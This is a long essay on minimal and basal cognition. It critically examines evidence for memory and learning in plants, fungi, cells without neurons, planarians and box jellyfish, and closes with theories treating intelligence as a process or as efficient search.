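In 2019, Umberto Castiello's group at the University of Padua reported that pea tendrils opened differently for thick and thin supports well before reaching them. The group, which had filmed the plants in three dimensions, compared this with the way a person's hand opens to fit a glass and took it as evidence that the plant plans its movement.

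The observation implies that the plant detects something about the support before touching it, which it could do in several ways. A thick post shades and reflects more light than a thin one. Since light already controls how fast each side of a shoot or tendril grows, a larger shadow could make the tendrils open differently without any plan. Dodder, a parasitic vine, finds its hosts by their scent, and a wooden post may also give off chemicals. Comparing clear and opaque posts of the same size would separate these explanations. If the tendrils followed the shadow, this would be a new case of growth directed by light. If they still matched the thickness, Castiello's interpretation would look stronger. Even then, as *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* says of dodder, selective sensitivity does not automatically amount to cognition.

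### Four criteria for a fungus

A fungus spends most of its life as a mycelium, a network of fine branching threads called hyphae that grow through soil or wood. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* that this network is cognitive in a minimal sense. The argument uses four criteria drawn from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulating systems, and enactivism, a philosophy which holds that cognition lies in an organism's interactions with its surroundings.

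| Criterion | Evidence from fungi |
|---|---|
| Using feedback to regulate behaviour | Regrowth towards the place where food used to be |
| Keeping internal conditions within the limits of survival | Control of water pressure and nutrient flow; moving into richer wood |
| Changing present behaviour because of past encounters | Better growth under stress after an earlier, milder stress |
| Flexibility over several time scales that prepares for the future | Spores that carry traces of the conditions in which they formed |

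Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy let the wood-rotting fungus *Phanerochaete velutina* grow from one block of wood across soil to another, then moved the original block to fresh soil with no food to find. More hyphae regrew from the side that had faced the second block. Šekrst admits that nobody seems to have replicated this, and that the block may simply have carried more living fragments on that side. The reply is that memory consists of a lasting bias in structure towards past food.

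That reply weakens a distinction Šekrst needs. A bent branch keeps a trace of the wind, but Šekrst does not count this as memory because the trace does nothing to keep the tree alive. Extra fragments on one side of a block could then count as memory only if they help the fungus. They plausibly do when the block stays where it was, since the food is still there. An experimenter could scrape the outer hyphae off every side before replanting the block. If the bias disappeared, leftover fragments would explain it.

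The evidence on stress is stronger. Andrade-Linares and colleagues warmed 19 kinds of soil fungus to 35 °C and later to 40 °C. Eight grew better at 40 °C than fungi that had not been warmed first, and in some fast-growing species this benefit halved in about five or six hours. The mould *Penicillium chrysogenum* coped better with severe drought for up to a week after a mild one, and yeast can keep its resistance to stress for up to five cell generations. Bacteria, plants and animals also show this kind of stress priming. Other biologists call it acclimation, and Šekrst accepts that memory and acclimation may lie on a continuum. The salt absorbed by the slime mould raised the same question of whether to call the effect memory.

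The spores are the least convincing case. *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a mould that can infect human lungs, produces genetically identical spores that germinate differently depending on the conditions in which their parent grew. Other work found that spores of this mould and two others make RNA suited to those conditions and store it until they germinate. Šekrst describes this both as anticipation and as bet-hedging, in which a fungus produces varied spores so that some will suit whatever conditions arise. These are different strategies, because an organism hedges when it cannot predict. The spore is also a new individual, so the fungus that uses the stored RNA is not the one that experienced the original conditions.

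The evidence also comes from different species, and no single fungus in the paper demonstrably meets all four criteria. Šekrst cautions that nobody has shown that electrical activity in fungi coordinates growth, but later cites the regularity of that activity to answer the objection that it is mere noise.

A robot vacuum cleaner can meet all four criteria as worded. It corrects its course when it hits a chair, returns to its dock before the battery runs out, cleans by a map it made on earlier runs, and over some weeks adjusts its schedule to the hours when the house is empty. Šekrst can reply that the second criterion requires *active* regulation, which the paper describes as autonomous and intrinsic to living systems. An engineer chose the robot's battery limit, whereas a fungus needs nutrients because it has to keep building itself.

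This reply excludes the robot only by making life a condition. It also fits badly with the views of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the paper's main authority. As Šekrst notes, Ashby's self-adjusting systems need not be living, so the robot qualifies if he is right. If life is necessary, the four criteria need a fifth, similar to the self-producing body that van Duijn and colleagues require. The four criteria also exclude few organisms. A bacterium that uses feedback to steer, maintains itself and becomes hardier after stress meets three of them.

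### Asking what plants can do

Lee's paper offers a way round disputes over whether plants are cognitive. Some philosophers, including Fred Adams, deny that plants are cognitive because they lack the right kind of representations. Defenders of plant cognition often reply with a theory, such as enactivism, that does not require representations. Each side then has to win a much older argument about the nature of the mind before the question about plants can be settled.

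Lee proposes asking which abilities typical of cognition plants have, how closely those abilities resemble the ones in animals, and what mechanisms produce them, instead of asking whether plants are cognitive. Lee calls this the piecemeal approach and compares it to the study of viruses. Deciding whether a virus is alive does little to explain how viruses resemble and differ from cells. Similarly, deciding that plants are not cognitive would not settle whether a pea can associate a fan with a lamp.

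One objection is that someone has to choose which abilities go on the list, and without a theory Lee cannot explain why learning belongs there and digestion does not. Lee accepts this, taking the list from common usage and leaving the explanation to others. A second objection is that Lee has changed the subject, because a critic like Adams can accept all the comparisons and still ask whether plants are *really* cognitive. Lee answers that the comparisons are one legitimate way of addressing that question. This answer is strongest if cognition has no essence, as some philosophers believe, because there would then be nothing further to find out, but Lee does not commit to that view.

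The pea dispute supports Lee's position, because Gagliano and Markel disagreed about stray light and the speed of phototropism, which no definition of cognition would have settled. Lee also suggests that viewing plants as cognitive is valuable mainly because it leads researchers to experiments they would not otherwise try, such as the pea maze.

The approach still depends on the quality of the experiments it compares. Lee reports that the *Mimosa* study ruled out blunted sensing, but the shake test did not. The approach also requires evidence about causes as well as abilities, and for plant learning that evidence is mostly missing. In 2014, Gagliano and colleagues suggested that *Mimosa* might store its training through calcium and calmodulin, a protein that is very similar in plants and animals and is involved in animal memory. They did not test the idea, but a botanist could do so by blocking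 calcium signals during the drops and checking the next day whether the plants still behaved as trained, provided that the leaves could still fold.

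## From cells without neurons to human brains

Plants and animals both inherited the protein calmodulin from a single-celled ancestor, but the evidence that it helps form memories comes only from animals. Two organisms can therefore share a protein without sharing the ability it supports in one of them. Biologists call such a protein conserved, meaning it has changed little since the lineages separated. Advocates of basal cognition often call cognition conserved too, but it is much less clear what has stayed the same.

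### What "conserved" can mean

Lyon and Cheng write that evolution is "a hoarder as well as an innovator" and tends to keep components and processes that work. According to Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, the first assumption of basal cognition is that much of animal cognition evolved from older capacities and mechanisms. Biologists can trace a protein's ancestry by comparing genes, because two long sequences rarely match unless they have a common origin. Tracing a capacity such as learning takes different evidence, because the capacity itself has no sequence to compare.

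Birds and bats inherited the same forelimb bones from a four-legged ancestor that could not fly, and they evolved flight separately. A paper dart also generates lift, so generating lift is not evidence of ancestry.

If slime moulds and humans both have memory, they may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor, as birds and bats inherited forelimbs. They may instead have evolved it separately, perhaps using the same inherited proteins. Or the similarity may lie only in the description, with both said to store information just as a bat and a paper dart are both said to generate lift. If they inherited memory, organisms related to both should usually have it too, and similar molecules should produce it. If they evolved it separately, a different arrangement of parts should produce a similar result in each. A shared description implies nothing about ancestry, but it may still help people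 predict what an organism will do next.

### Parts of the neuron before neurons

When a neuron fires, channels in its membrane let charged atoms through, and the change in voltage travels along the cell. At the far end, it opens channels that let in calcium, which makes small packets of signalling chemicals fuse with the membrane and release the chemicals. Receptors on the next cell detect them. Some cells also pass electrical signals directly to their neighbours through channels called gap junctions.

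Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, argue that ion channels, gap junctions and signalling chemicals are much older than nervous systems, and that neurons "merely optimized them for speed". Bacteria in a biofilm, a dense colony attached to a surface, coordinate their activity with waves of potassium that pass from cell to cell.

Placozoans have much of this machinery but no neurons. These flat discs, up to a few millimetres across, live in warm seas, glide on cilia and pause to digest algae underneath them. *Neuropeptidergic integration of behavior in Trichoplax adhaerens, an animal without synapses* describes secretory cells, mostly around the animal's edge, that contain voltage-controlled calcium channels. These cells also contain SNARE proteins, which fuse packets of chemicals with the cell membrane, as they do in nerve endings.

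*Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* compares gene activity in single cells from four kinds of placozoan. Fourteen types of cell that secrete peptides (short chains of amino acids) make components typical of neurons, including the scaffold that organizes the sending side of a synapse. These cells also develop from precursors whose gene activity resembles that of cells about to become neurons. Sponges and comb jellies lack this pattern.

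The simplest interpretation is that these groups of genes first worked together in signalling between nearby cells, and that the ancestors of jellyfish and humans later used them to build neurons. Comb jellies have nerve cells but lack the pattern, which suggests that neurons may have evolved more than once. Placozoans might instead descend from animals that had neurons and lost them, and the shared components would then be remnants of those neurons. Either way, placozoans and humans inherited the components from a common ancestor.

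But many of these parts do jobs unrelated or only loosely related to cognition. Cells use SNARE proteins for all kinds of secretion, and *Placozoan secretory cell types implicated in feeding* describes other placozoan cells that release digestive enzymes or mucus. The better evidence for an inherited ability is that peptides from the secretory cells trigger coordinated behaviour in the whole animal, and peptides also carry signals in nervous systems. Controlling behaviour by releasing peptides may therefore be older than neurons, but it does not require learning.

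### Spaced pulses in kidney cells

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that people remember lists of syllables better if they spread out their study sessions. Bees, fruit flies and sea slugs also remember more after spaced training, and Gelber reported the same for *Paramecium*. *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues, 2024) reports a test for this effect in human cells in a dish.

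The group had previously studied sea slug neurons, in which the signalling chemical serotonin helps form memories by activating two enzymes, PKA and PKC. To imitate serotonin, they used the drugs forskolin, which activates PKA, and TPA, which activates PKC. Both enzymes attach phosphate groups to other proteins, starting a chain of reactions that activates a protein called ERK. ERK helps activate CREB, which switches on a set of genes. In neurons, ERK and CREB are important for long-term memory.

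As a stand-in for memory, the group gave the cells an extra gene that CREB switches on. The gene makes a short-lived version of luciferase, the enzyme that lights up fireflies, so the amount of light showed how active the gene was at the time rather than how much enzyme had built up earlier.

Most of the experiments used neuroblastoma cells, which come from a cancer of immature nerve cells. The cells received one three-minute pulse of the drugs, four such pulses ten minutes apart, or a single twelve-minute pulse. Four hours later, four pulses of both drugs had produced about 1.4 times as much luciferase as one pulse, and after 24 hours about 2.8 times as much. With TPA alone, the level after 24 hours was 29% above that of untreated cells following one pulse and 391% above it following four pulses. If each pulse had independently added 29%, four pulses would have added only 116%.

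Spaced pulses also worked better than the 12-minute pulse, which delivered the drug for the same total time. The best interval was 10 minutes for TPA and 20 minutes for forskolin. Blocking CREB nearly eliminated the difference between spaced and continuous treatment.

The group then repeated the main comparison with TPA in human embryonic kidney cells. After 24 hours, four spaced pulses again produced significantly more luciferase than one long pulse (p = 0.0005, in eight independent experiments). The effect therefore does not depend on neuroblastoma cells' resemblance to neurons. The 2.8-fold difference comes from neuroblastoma cells and compares four pulses with one short pulse, so it does not measure the spacing effect in kidney cells.

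Cells could produce much of this pattern with a single fading store and fixed rules. Suppose each pulse, short or long, adds one unit to the store, and half the store fades every ten minutes. One pulse then leaves 1 unit. Four pulses ten minutes apart leave 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9 units. Four pulses 20 minutes apart leave about 1.3, and four pulses 30 minutes apart about 1.1. If later gene activity rises steeply with the size of the store, ten minutes is the best of these intervals, as it was for TPA. Two pulses half an hour apart leave only 1.1 units, which agrees with the group's finding that two pulses had no lasting effect. *Engineering Basal Cognition* likewise presents minimal genetic circuits for the spacing effect.

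In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non-brain cells*, Kukushkin says the cells show "literally the same process with the same evolutionary roots", a claim about inheritance. In Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025), he adds that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks memory works differently in different types of cell. The magazine reports that Gershman agrees, but he also argues that different physical mechanisms can produce the same cognitive process, just as one could write a letter with a pen, a typewriter or a computer. On that view, a slime mould and a person could both have memory without having inherited any of it from a common ancestor.

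Gershman also argues that natural selection could have produced the spacing effect more than once, because it would benefit any organism. Signals that recur at intervals suggest a stable environment, where it is useful to keep what one has learned, while a single burst of signals may be a fluke.

Results from kidney cells can't show which of these views is right. Every cell in a human body carries essentially the same genes, so kidney cells and neurons would be expected to use the same proteins. Kidney cells also come from a lineage that has had neurons for more than half a billion years. A better test of inheritance would use choanoflagellates, the single-celled organisms most closely related to animals. If spaced pulses worked better in them and this depended on proteins related to ERK, the effect would probably be older than neurons. If it depended on very different proteins, separate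 evolution would be more likely.

Kukushkin told PsyPost that the process also serves the same function in both kinds of cell, but the experiment does not show this. The light came from a gene that the experimenters had added, and the group left it to future studies to find out whether spaced pulses change how the cells respond to later ones. In neuroscience, memory usually means a lasting effect of experience that changes later behaviour. Kukushkin thinks it arbitrary to require behaviour, because neurons taken from a trained sea slug still hold the change even though they can no longer move anything. But that change would alter the intact slug's behaviour, and nobody has identified a comparable role for the change in a kidney cell. Gershman goes further and told Quanta Magazine that even a footprint is a memory, a definition that certainly includes the change in kidney cells but also includes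 marks left in nonliving things.

### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A trunk with its head and tail cut off normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment from Michael Levin's laboratory in which freshly cut trunks spent their first three days in octanol. Octanol blocks gap junctions, which divides the tissue into smaller regions with different voltages, and it washes out of the worm within a day.

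Three weeks later, 25% of nearly 600 trunks had grown a head at each end, and another 72% looked like normal worms. The group cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, and 23% of 155 grew two heads, which untreated trunks of this size never do. The proportion stayed at about a quarter through further rounds of cutting. If some worms had escaped the drug, that proportion should have fallen with each round, as affected worms grew two heads and left the normal-looking group. The constant proportion suggests that the drug changed nearly all of the worms, and that whether each grew one head or two was a matter of chance.

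Durant and colleagues then looked for what the treatment had changed in the normal-looking worms. Their tissues, the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails, and the distribution of their dividing stem cells all appeared normal. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that in worms that later grew two heads, the cells near the tail were less negative inside than usual, like those in the head. The group gave two-headed worms a drug that makes cells more negative inside, and cut them again. Of these worms, 34% regrew with one head and kept that form through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the two-headed worms not given the drug stayed two-headed.

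Octanol is an imprecise way to test the role of voltage because gap junctions also carry small molecules. Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration*, changed the voltage more directly by making wounded tissue less negative for the first three hours after cutting. This changed gene activity within six hours and led to worms with two heads. Voltage therefore seems to be part of the cause, though the dye in the earlier study showed only the outermost cell layers.

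Levin's *Bioelectric networks* compares the treatment to planting a false memory in an animal. Alternatively, the tissue may have a switch between head and tail that the treatment leaves more likely to flip. *An insight into planarian regeneration* reports that silencing a single gene, *β-catenin-1*, makes planarians grow heads at any wound. Durant and colleagues reply that current accounts based on such genes do not explain why the two-headed form persists or why voltage can reverse it. They also expect voltage to work by controlling these genes, so the two accounts are compatible.

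The flatworms clearly keep a lasting trace of what happened to them, but it is difficult to say what the trace is information about. A habituated *Stentor* responds less to a tap that is in fact harmless. Octanol gives the worm no information about how many heads it needs, and growing a second head does not help it adjust to octanol. Shettleworth's definition concerns information from the environment, so the flatworms are a weak example of cognition in that sense. They are better evidence that it is useful to describe tissue in terms of stored information, because that idea led the group to a treatment that returned the worms to having one head.

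The trunks also contain nerve cords, so the experiment does not show that cells without neurons store the memory. Baluška and Levin describe other planarian experiments in which tail fragments of trained worms grew new brains and then showed signs of the training. They say the mechanism is unknown. Since the tails also keep part of the nervous system, these results may show only that some of the memory was outside the brain.

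### Learning in a jellyfish

Box jellyfish have neurons but no central brain. The Caribbean species *Tripedalia cystophora*, about a centimetre across, has four small nerve centres called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about a thousand neurons. It hunts tiny crustaceans between mangrove roots that could tear its body. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), it judges how far away a root is by how dark the root looks against the water. The same root looks paler in murky water, so the animal has to adjust its judgement as the water's clarity changes.

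Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and their colleagues put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey and white stripes on the wall, which would look like distant roots to a jellyfish. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that the animals at first kept swimming into the wall. Over about seven minutes, their average distance from it grew from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs wants to see more animals tested, because the group was small and its performance varied a lot.

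The second experiment is more convincing because it controlled for sensitization. The researchers cut off rhopalia and showed them pale grey bars, which the rhopalia ignored at first. They then paired the bars with a weak electric pulse that imitated a collision. After five training sessions, the rhopalia responded to the bars with the signals that normally make a jellyfish swim away. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that the rhopalia were no more responsive than usual when the bars and pulses did not occur together. The tests of peas and amoebae had no unpaired group.

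*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the same journal as the study, says nobody had previously shown convincingly that any cnidarian could learn to do something for a desired outcome. Cnidarians are the group that includes jellyfish, sea anemones and *Hydra*. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists earlier failures to find associative learning in cnidarians and one positive report, in a sea anemone, that others could not reproduce. More recent work by Gaëlle Botton-Amiot and her colleagues suggests that anemones have similar abilities. Botton-Amiot infers that learning is probably widespread in the group, whose common ancestor may already have had it.

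Nagayasu Nakanishi, an evolutionary biologist, points out that learning may instead have evolved several times, and that similar mechanisms in different animals would suggest common ancestry. The jellyfish is promising for this comparison because its rhopalium is small and can learn when separated from the body. But even if jellyfish and humans inherited associative learning from a common ancestor, that ancestor probably had neurons. Bielecki suggests that learning may be "an integral part of nerve cells". If so, that would not show that cells without neurons can learn associations.

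### What neurons add

Biologists can study what neurons contribute by removing them. The freshwater polyp *Hydra* has a simple net of neurons, and since the 1970s biologists have been able to eliminate the stem cells that produce them. After several weeks the animal has no nerve net but survives if fed by hand. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* (Hanson, 2023) describes how these animals grow a misshapen body with irregular tentacles and take about a day longer than normal to regrow a head. They still regrow the head and foot at the correct ends. Grafting in stem cells from a normal *Hydra* restores the usual shape.

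The treatment also removes the stinging cells, gland cells and germ cells, so its effects can't be attributed to the loss of neurons alone. Even so, *Hydra* can organize its body without neurons, which makes it more plausible that other tissues store information about body plans, as Levin proposes. Hanson describes the differences in how *Hydra* without neurons build their bodies as mostly quantitative. A more serious change is that they can't eat unless a person puts food in their mouths.

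Speed is the most obvious advantage of neurons. Lyon and Cheng cite a calculation that a chemical would take about 40 seconds to diffuse from one end of a *Paramecium* to the other. A rough formula for this is

t = L²/2D

where L is the distance and D measures how fast the chemical spreads. With a distance of 200 micrometres and a typical D of 500 square micrometres per second for a small molecule, t is 40 seconds. Because the distance is squared, diffusion takes about 28 hours to cover a centimetre and over 30 years to cover a metre. The fluid in a slime mould's tubes, at up to a millimetre per second, would take at least ten seconds to flow a centimetre. A nerve impulse travelling at one metre per second takes a hundredth of a second.

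Organisms with and without neurons differ in signalling speed by degree, because *Paramecium* and the Venus flytrap also use electrical impulses. Speed still affects what an animal can do, since a jellyfish that took a minute to respond to a root in its path would hit it.

The wiring of neurons comes closer to a difference in kind. A secreted peptide affects any nearby cell with the right receptor, so the number of separate messages depends on how many different peptides and receptors there are. A neuron can send the same chemical to selected cells some distance away without affecting the cells in between. The thousand neurons of one rhopalium could in principle form 999,000 different one-way connections, and experience could strengthen some without affecting the others. Baluška and Levin reply that networks of linked elements that change with use also exist inside cells and between tissues.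 The slime mould's tubes are an example. However, a tube carries everything dissolved in the fluid wherever the fluid goes, so it can't keep many messages separate.

Memory depends less on present stimuli in animals with large brains. Kukushkin remarks that people usually think of memory as closing their eyes and thinking back to yesterday, but that memory researchers mean something else. A slime mould responds to its trail only on contact, and the trained jellyfish responds when it sees a pale bar, so neither case shows that an organism can recall something that is not present.

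Some organisms without neurons act on records of past events. The leaves of the Cretan mallow keep turning towards the direction of sunrise for days after their last sunrise, and slime moulds slow down when the next cold spell is due. But each record serves a single response. A person who remembers where the sun rose can use that to pitch a tent, find the way home or correct someone else's map. If experiments showed that mallow could use the direction of sunrise for a new task, the difference between its memory and a person's would look more like one of degree. So far, no organism without neurons has been shown to use one memory for many purposes.

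Language is the best candidate for a difference in kind between human cognition and that of other living things. Bacteria such as *Myxococcus xanthus*, which hunts in groups, coordinate by exchanging signals, and this counts as communication in Lyon's broad sense. If each signal has a fixed meaning, 150 signals give 150 messages. A child who knows 100 nouns and 50 verbs can form 500,000 sentences with a noun, a verb and another noun, most of which the child has never heard. Chemicals can also have combined effects, but grammar lets word order determine who did what to whom. Baluška and Levin don't claim that the systems they describe have symbols of this sort. Humans use inherited neurons to produce language, but language itself appears to have evolved only in the human lineage, so an account that starts from bacteria can explain much of what language depends on without explaining what is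 new about it.

### Choices that look alike

Slime moulds, honeybees and people all make the same apparent mistake of letting a worse third option, or decoy, change their preference between two others. If they inherited this tendency, their common ancestor, a single cell that lived before animals, must already have had it. There is little support for inheritance, because nobody has identified shared genes or proteins that produce the effect in all three.

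The effect can arise whenever an organism measures each quality against the range of what is on offer. Suppose that option A scores 10 for food and 4 for darkness, and option B scores 4 for food and 10 for darkness. The options are 6 points apart on each quality. Dividing each score by this range and adding the results gives 14/6, or 2.33, for both, so the organism has no preference. Adding a decoy with 8 for food and 2 for darkness leaves the range for food at 6 but widens the range for darkness to 8. The total for A is now 10/6 + 4/8, or 2.17, and the total for B is 4/6 + 10/8, or 1.92. The organism now prefers A, although the decoy itself totals only 1.58.

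Measuring against a range is useful because no sensor can respond accurately to every possible intensity. *E. coli* does something comparable when it responds to proportional changes in concentration, but it uses proteins that animals do not use for this. Natural selection could therefore have produced similar adjustments independently in many lineages, with the decoy effect as a side effect.

The calculation also gives a test for slime moulds. A decoy that is worst for darkness should make the cell more likely to choose the option with more food, as above, while a decoy with 2 for food and 8 for darkness should make it more likely to choose the darker option. If the direction of the effect depended instead on where the decoy was in the dish, competition between feeding sites for the cell's fluid would be a better explanation. The similarity to bees and people would then come from how the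 observer described the choices, and we would learn little from it about how natural selection shapes decisions.

The way fluid divides between a slime mould's tubes is enough to make its preference for the shorter of two routes resemble Weber's law.

### How much of cognition is shared

There is strong evidence that nervous systems inherited parts from cells without neurons, including ion channels, enzymes that attach phosphate groups, and the machinery for releasing signals. There is some evidence that the control of behaviour by peptides was inherited from early animals, and much less that learning was inherited. Habituation in *Stentor* shares only part of its chemistry with learning in animals. There is good evidence of associative learning in cnidarians and in animals with brains, so it may be as old as the first nervous systems. To show that it was inherited from before then, researchers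 would need to demonstrate it reliably in single cells and then find evidence of a common mechanism.

Convergence is more plausible for abilities that solve a widespread problem, such as comparing the present with the recent past, ignoring harmless events or retaining what was learned from spaced signals. Biologists have good reasons to expect these abilities to evolve repeatedly, but they have rarely compared related species to test whether they did. If the abilities did evolve separately, biologists could still learn from a bacterium which solutions are possible, but they would learn little about the steps by which human memory evolved.

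Under broad definitions of cognition, all living things can be described as cognitive. Baluška and Levin propose a stricter standard. They count a system as cognitive to the extent that a cognitive model improves prediction or control of its behaviour. The measurements of information in *E. coli* and the treatment that restored one-headed flatworms both fit this standard well. The kidney cells fit it less well so far, because a model of a fading store predicts the results just as accurately whether or not the store is called a memory.

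## Whether intelligence is a process or a state

Gershman assumes that cognition is a process when he argues that different physical mechanisms can produce the same cognitive process. Many advocates of the broad view extend this to intelligence. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a paper mainly about AI safety, rejects the idea that intelligence is a single thing confined to human brains, and describes it as "a process" that emerges in networks of information processors. But people who agree that intelligence is a process and not a state may be rejecting quite different ideas.

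### States, processes and capacities

An electric kettle illustrates the difference between a state, a process and a capacity. The temperature of its water at noon is a state, a condition at one instant. Boiling is a process that takes time and needs a continuing supply of heat. The kettle's ability to boil a litre of water in three minutes is a capacity, which it keeps even when it is cold and empty in a cupboard.

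If "state" means a momentary condition, the claim that intelligence is not a state is uncontroversial, since hardly anyone believes that an organism's intelligence could be measured at a single instant. If "state" means a stable trait, the claim contradicts the view of many psychologists that each person has a fairly constant level of ability. Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Cognition and Intelligence*, describes the tradition of mental testing, which measures intelligence by total scores on standard sets of tests. Such a score describes a lasting capacity more than a momentary condition. But a constant score does not imply a fixed amount of something in the head. A child can keep the same IQ for years while becoming able to do far more, because the score compares the child with others of the same age.

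Dodig-Crnkovic contrasts this with a life-centred tradition, in which cognition is the ongoing process of life and intelligence is the competency of that process when conditions are new or uncertain. Because a competency is a capacity, only cognition is strictly a process, even in this tradition, which more readily includes slime moulds.

### The argument from what organisms do

The argument that intelligence is a process starts from the verbs used to define cognition. Organisms acquire information, transform it and act on it, all of which takes time. Yoneoka and Takamatsu define learning in single cells as a change of internal state in response to a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in behaviour towards the same stimulus. Learning in this sense requires a response before the experience and another after it, so that the two can be compared. The time needed varies widely. *E. coli*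 compares concentrations over about ten seconds, whereas the slime mould solves problems by modifying its rhythmic contractions, which according to *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* is "often clocked in hours rather than seconds". The verb "store" fits the argument less well, because it can mean either putting something away or simply having it there, which is a state.

The next premise is that a snapshot of a cell does not show whether it is comparing, learning or choosing. Suppose a biologist instantly froze a bacterium and recorded every methyl group on its receptors. The frozen cell would have the same arrangement of molecules as it had while swimming, but it would not be comparing anything, because the comparison consists of changes in kinase activity over several seconds.

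However, someone who knew the adaptation equation could work out from the snapshot what the cell would do next. For example, if kinase activity was below its resting level, methylation was about to rise. A momentary state can therefore determine a process without being that process. Learning is harder to identify from a snapshot, because the word also refers to how the cell reached its present state. Boussard and colleagues reproduced part of the effect of training by putting salt into untrained slime moulds. If they had reproduced all of it, the trained and untrained moulds might have been identical inside, though only one group had been trained.

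The last premise is that the same operations occur in different materials. Bacteria keep a trace of the recent past in methyl groups, and slime moulds keep one in the widths of their tubes. Whether these are the same operation depends on how finely one describes it. "Comparing the present with the past" fits both organisms, but a description that included the ten-second limit or the logarithmic response would fit only the bacterium. The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to separating functions from the parts that perform them. She argues that functions evolve together with particular structures in particular lineages, so biologists cannot simply assign an animal's cognitive functions to a distant relative.

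Advocates conclude from these premises that we should identify intelligence by what an organism does, not by whether it has a brain or how much of some fixed quantity it has. The premises do count against requiring a brain, provided that the operations really are the same in organisms with and without one. But intelligence could still be a lasting capacity that comes in measurable amounts, even if we discover it through processes. Sprinting also takes time, a photograph does not show who is fast, and people, horses and ostriches can all sprint. We find out who is fast by watching races, but a sprinter is still fast between races, and we can measure how fast.

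Intelligence also takes more than activity. *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* (2026), a mathematical account of electrical signals in networks of protein-like molecules, treats activity, information and intelligence as three separate things. A quieter network may carry more information about its surroundings than one whose parts all swing strongly together, if it responds differently and repeatably to different stimuli. Intelligence in this account also requires memory, adaptation, good performance and robustness. Nobody can observe robustness in a single run. Comparing many runs establishes what the network can reliably do, which is a capacity.

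### Maturana on living and cognition

Humberto Maturana argued that cognition is the activity of staying alive. He began *Biology of Cognition* (1970) by asking what cognition is as a function and as a process, and answered both questions by examining how living things are organized.

A cell's enzymes release energy from food, and the cell uses that energy to build proteins, including the enzymes themselves. Maturana called this organization circular because it produces itself. In his view, everything else about an organism serves to maintain this organization.

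Each turn of the circle needs something from outside, such as a molecule of sugar. Maturana reasoned that because the cell keeps returning to the same internal state, its organization implies a prediction that an interaction that happened once will happen again. The prediction is about a class of events, so any molecule of the right sugar will do. If it fails, the organism disintegrates. Maturana concluded that living systems are "inferential systems", and that an organism's cognitive domain is the set of interactions it can enter without losing its organization.

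Maturana defined a cognitive system as one that can act, within its domain of interactions, in ways that matter for its own maintenance, and cognition as the acting itself. He concluded that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and that this holds for organisms with and without a nervous system. Neurons widen the range of things an organism can respond to, but the nervous system "does not create cognition".

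A petrol engine also returns to the same state on every cycle and needs more fuel to continue, so in this sense of "prediction" its organization predicts petrol. But the engine does not make its own parts, and an empty tank does not destroy it. Self-production therefore distinguishes the cell from the engine, and describing the cell as predictive adds little. The claim that staying alive involves predictions of this kind will not persuade someone who doubts that staying alive is enough for cognition.

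Maturana's account of what neurons add has also held up poorly. In his view, an organism without a nervous system interacts only with physical and chemical events, such as absorbing a molecule or capturing a photon, and not with the relations between them. A cat, by contrast, can respond to a bird, which it sees through relations between the activities of many cells in its eyes. But *E. coli* responds to the ratio between a chemical's concentration now and its concentration a few seconds ago, which is a relation between events. Maturana left some room for this by writing "a nervous system (or its functional equivalent)". If a cluster of receptors counts as an equivalent, an organism does not need neurons to respond to relations.

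The essay also fits poorly with the claim that cognition is information processing. Maturana noted that people describe sense organs as gathering information and nervous systems as coding it, and he asked what either phrase means. He thought that experience changes an organism so that it responds differently, and that an observer describes this as recall. On this view of memory, the organism does not consult stored pictures of the world before deciding. This is a good description of methylation in *E. coli*, which changes how the receptors respond without any part of the cell looking anything up.

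Maturana wrote about wider and narrower cognitive domains but gave no scale for comparing how well different organisms do the same task. People ordinarily think of intelligence as a matter of degree, but being alive usually is not.

### Intelligence as efficient search

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes a scale for intelligence. It builds on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1970s described human problem solving as a search. Someone solving a puzzle starts in one state and looks for a sequence of allowed moves that leads to the goal. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length, so a skilled solver avoids trying most of them.

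Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem space by five things:

- the states a system can be in, including its goal states
- the moves that take it from one state to another, each with a cost
- the constraints that forbid some moves
- an evaluation, which ranks states by how good they are for the system
- a horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the system can take into account

For the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, the states are positions on about 500 patches of its membrane, and the moves are protrusions about 3 micrometres long, made roughly every 15 seconds. Its horizon is about one step, because the chemical it follows diffuses across the cell in a third of a second. For a regenerating flatworm, the estimated horizon is about 22,000 one-second steps, the time a stem cell takes to prepare for division.

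They define intelligence as "the capacity for effective searches" that reach a goal despite unforeseen obstacles, and measure it by

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost for the organism to reach its goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk through the same space. K is 0 for an organism that does no better than chance, 1 for one that is ten times more efficient and 2 for one that is a hundred times more efficient. Savings at independent stages add up, so an organism that saves a factor of ten at one stage and a hundred at the next has a K of 3.

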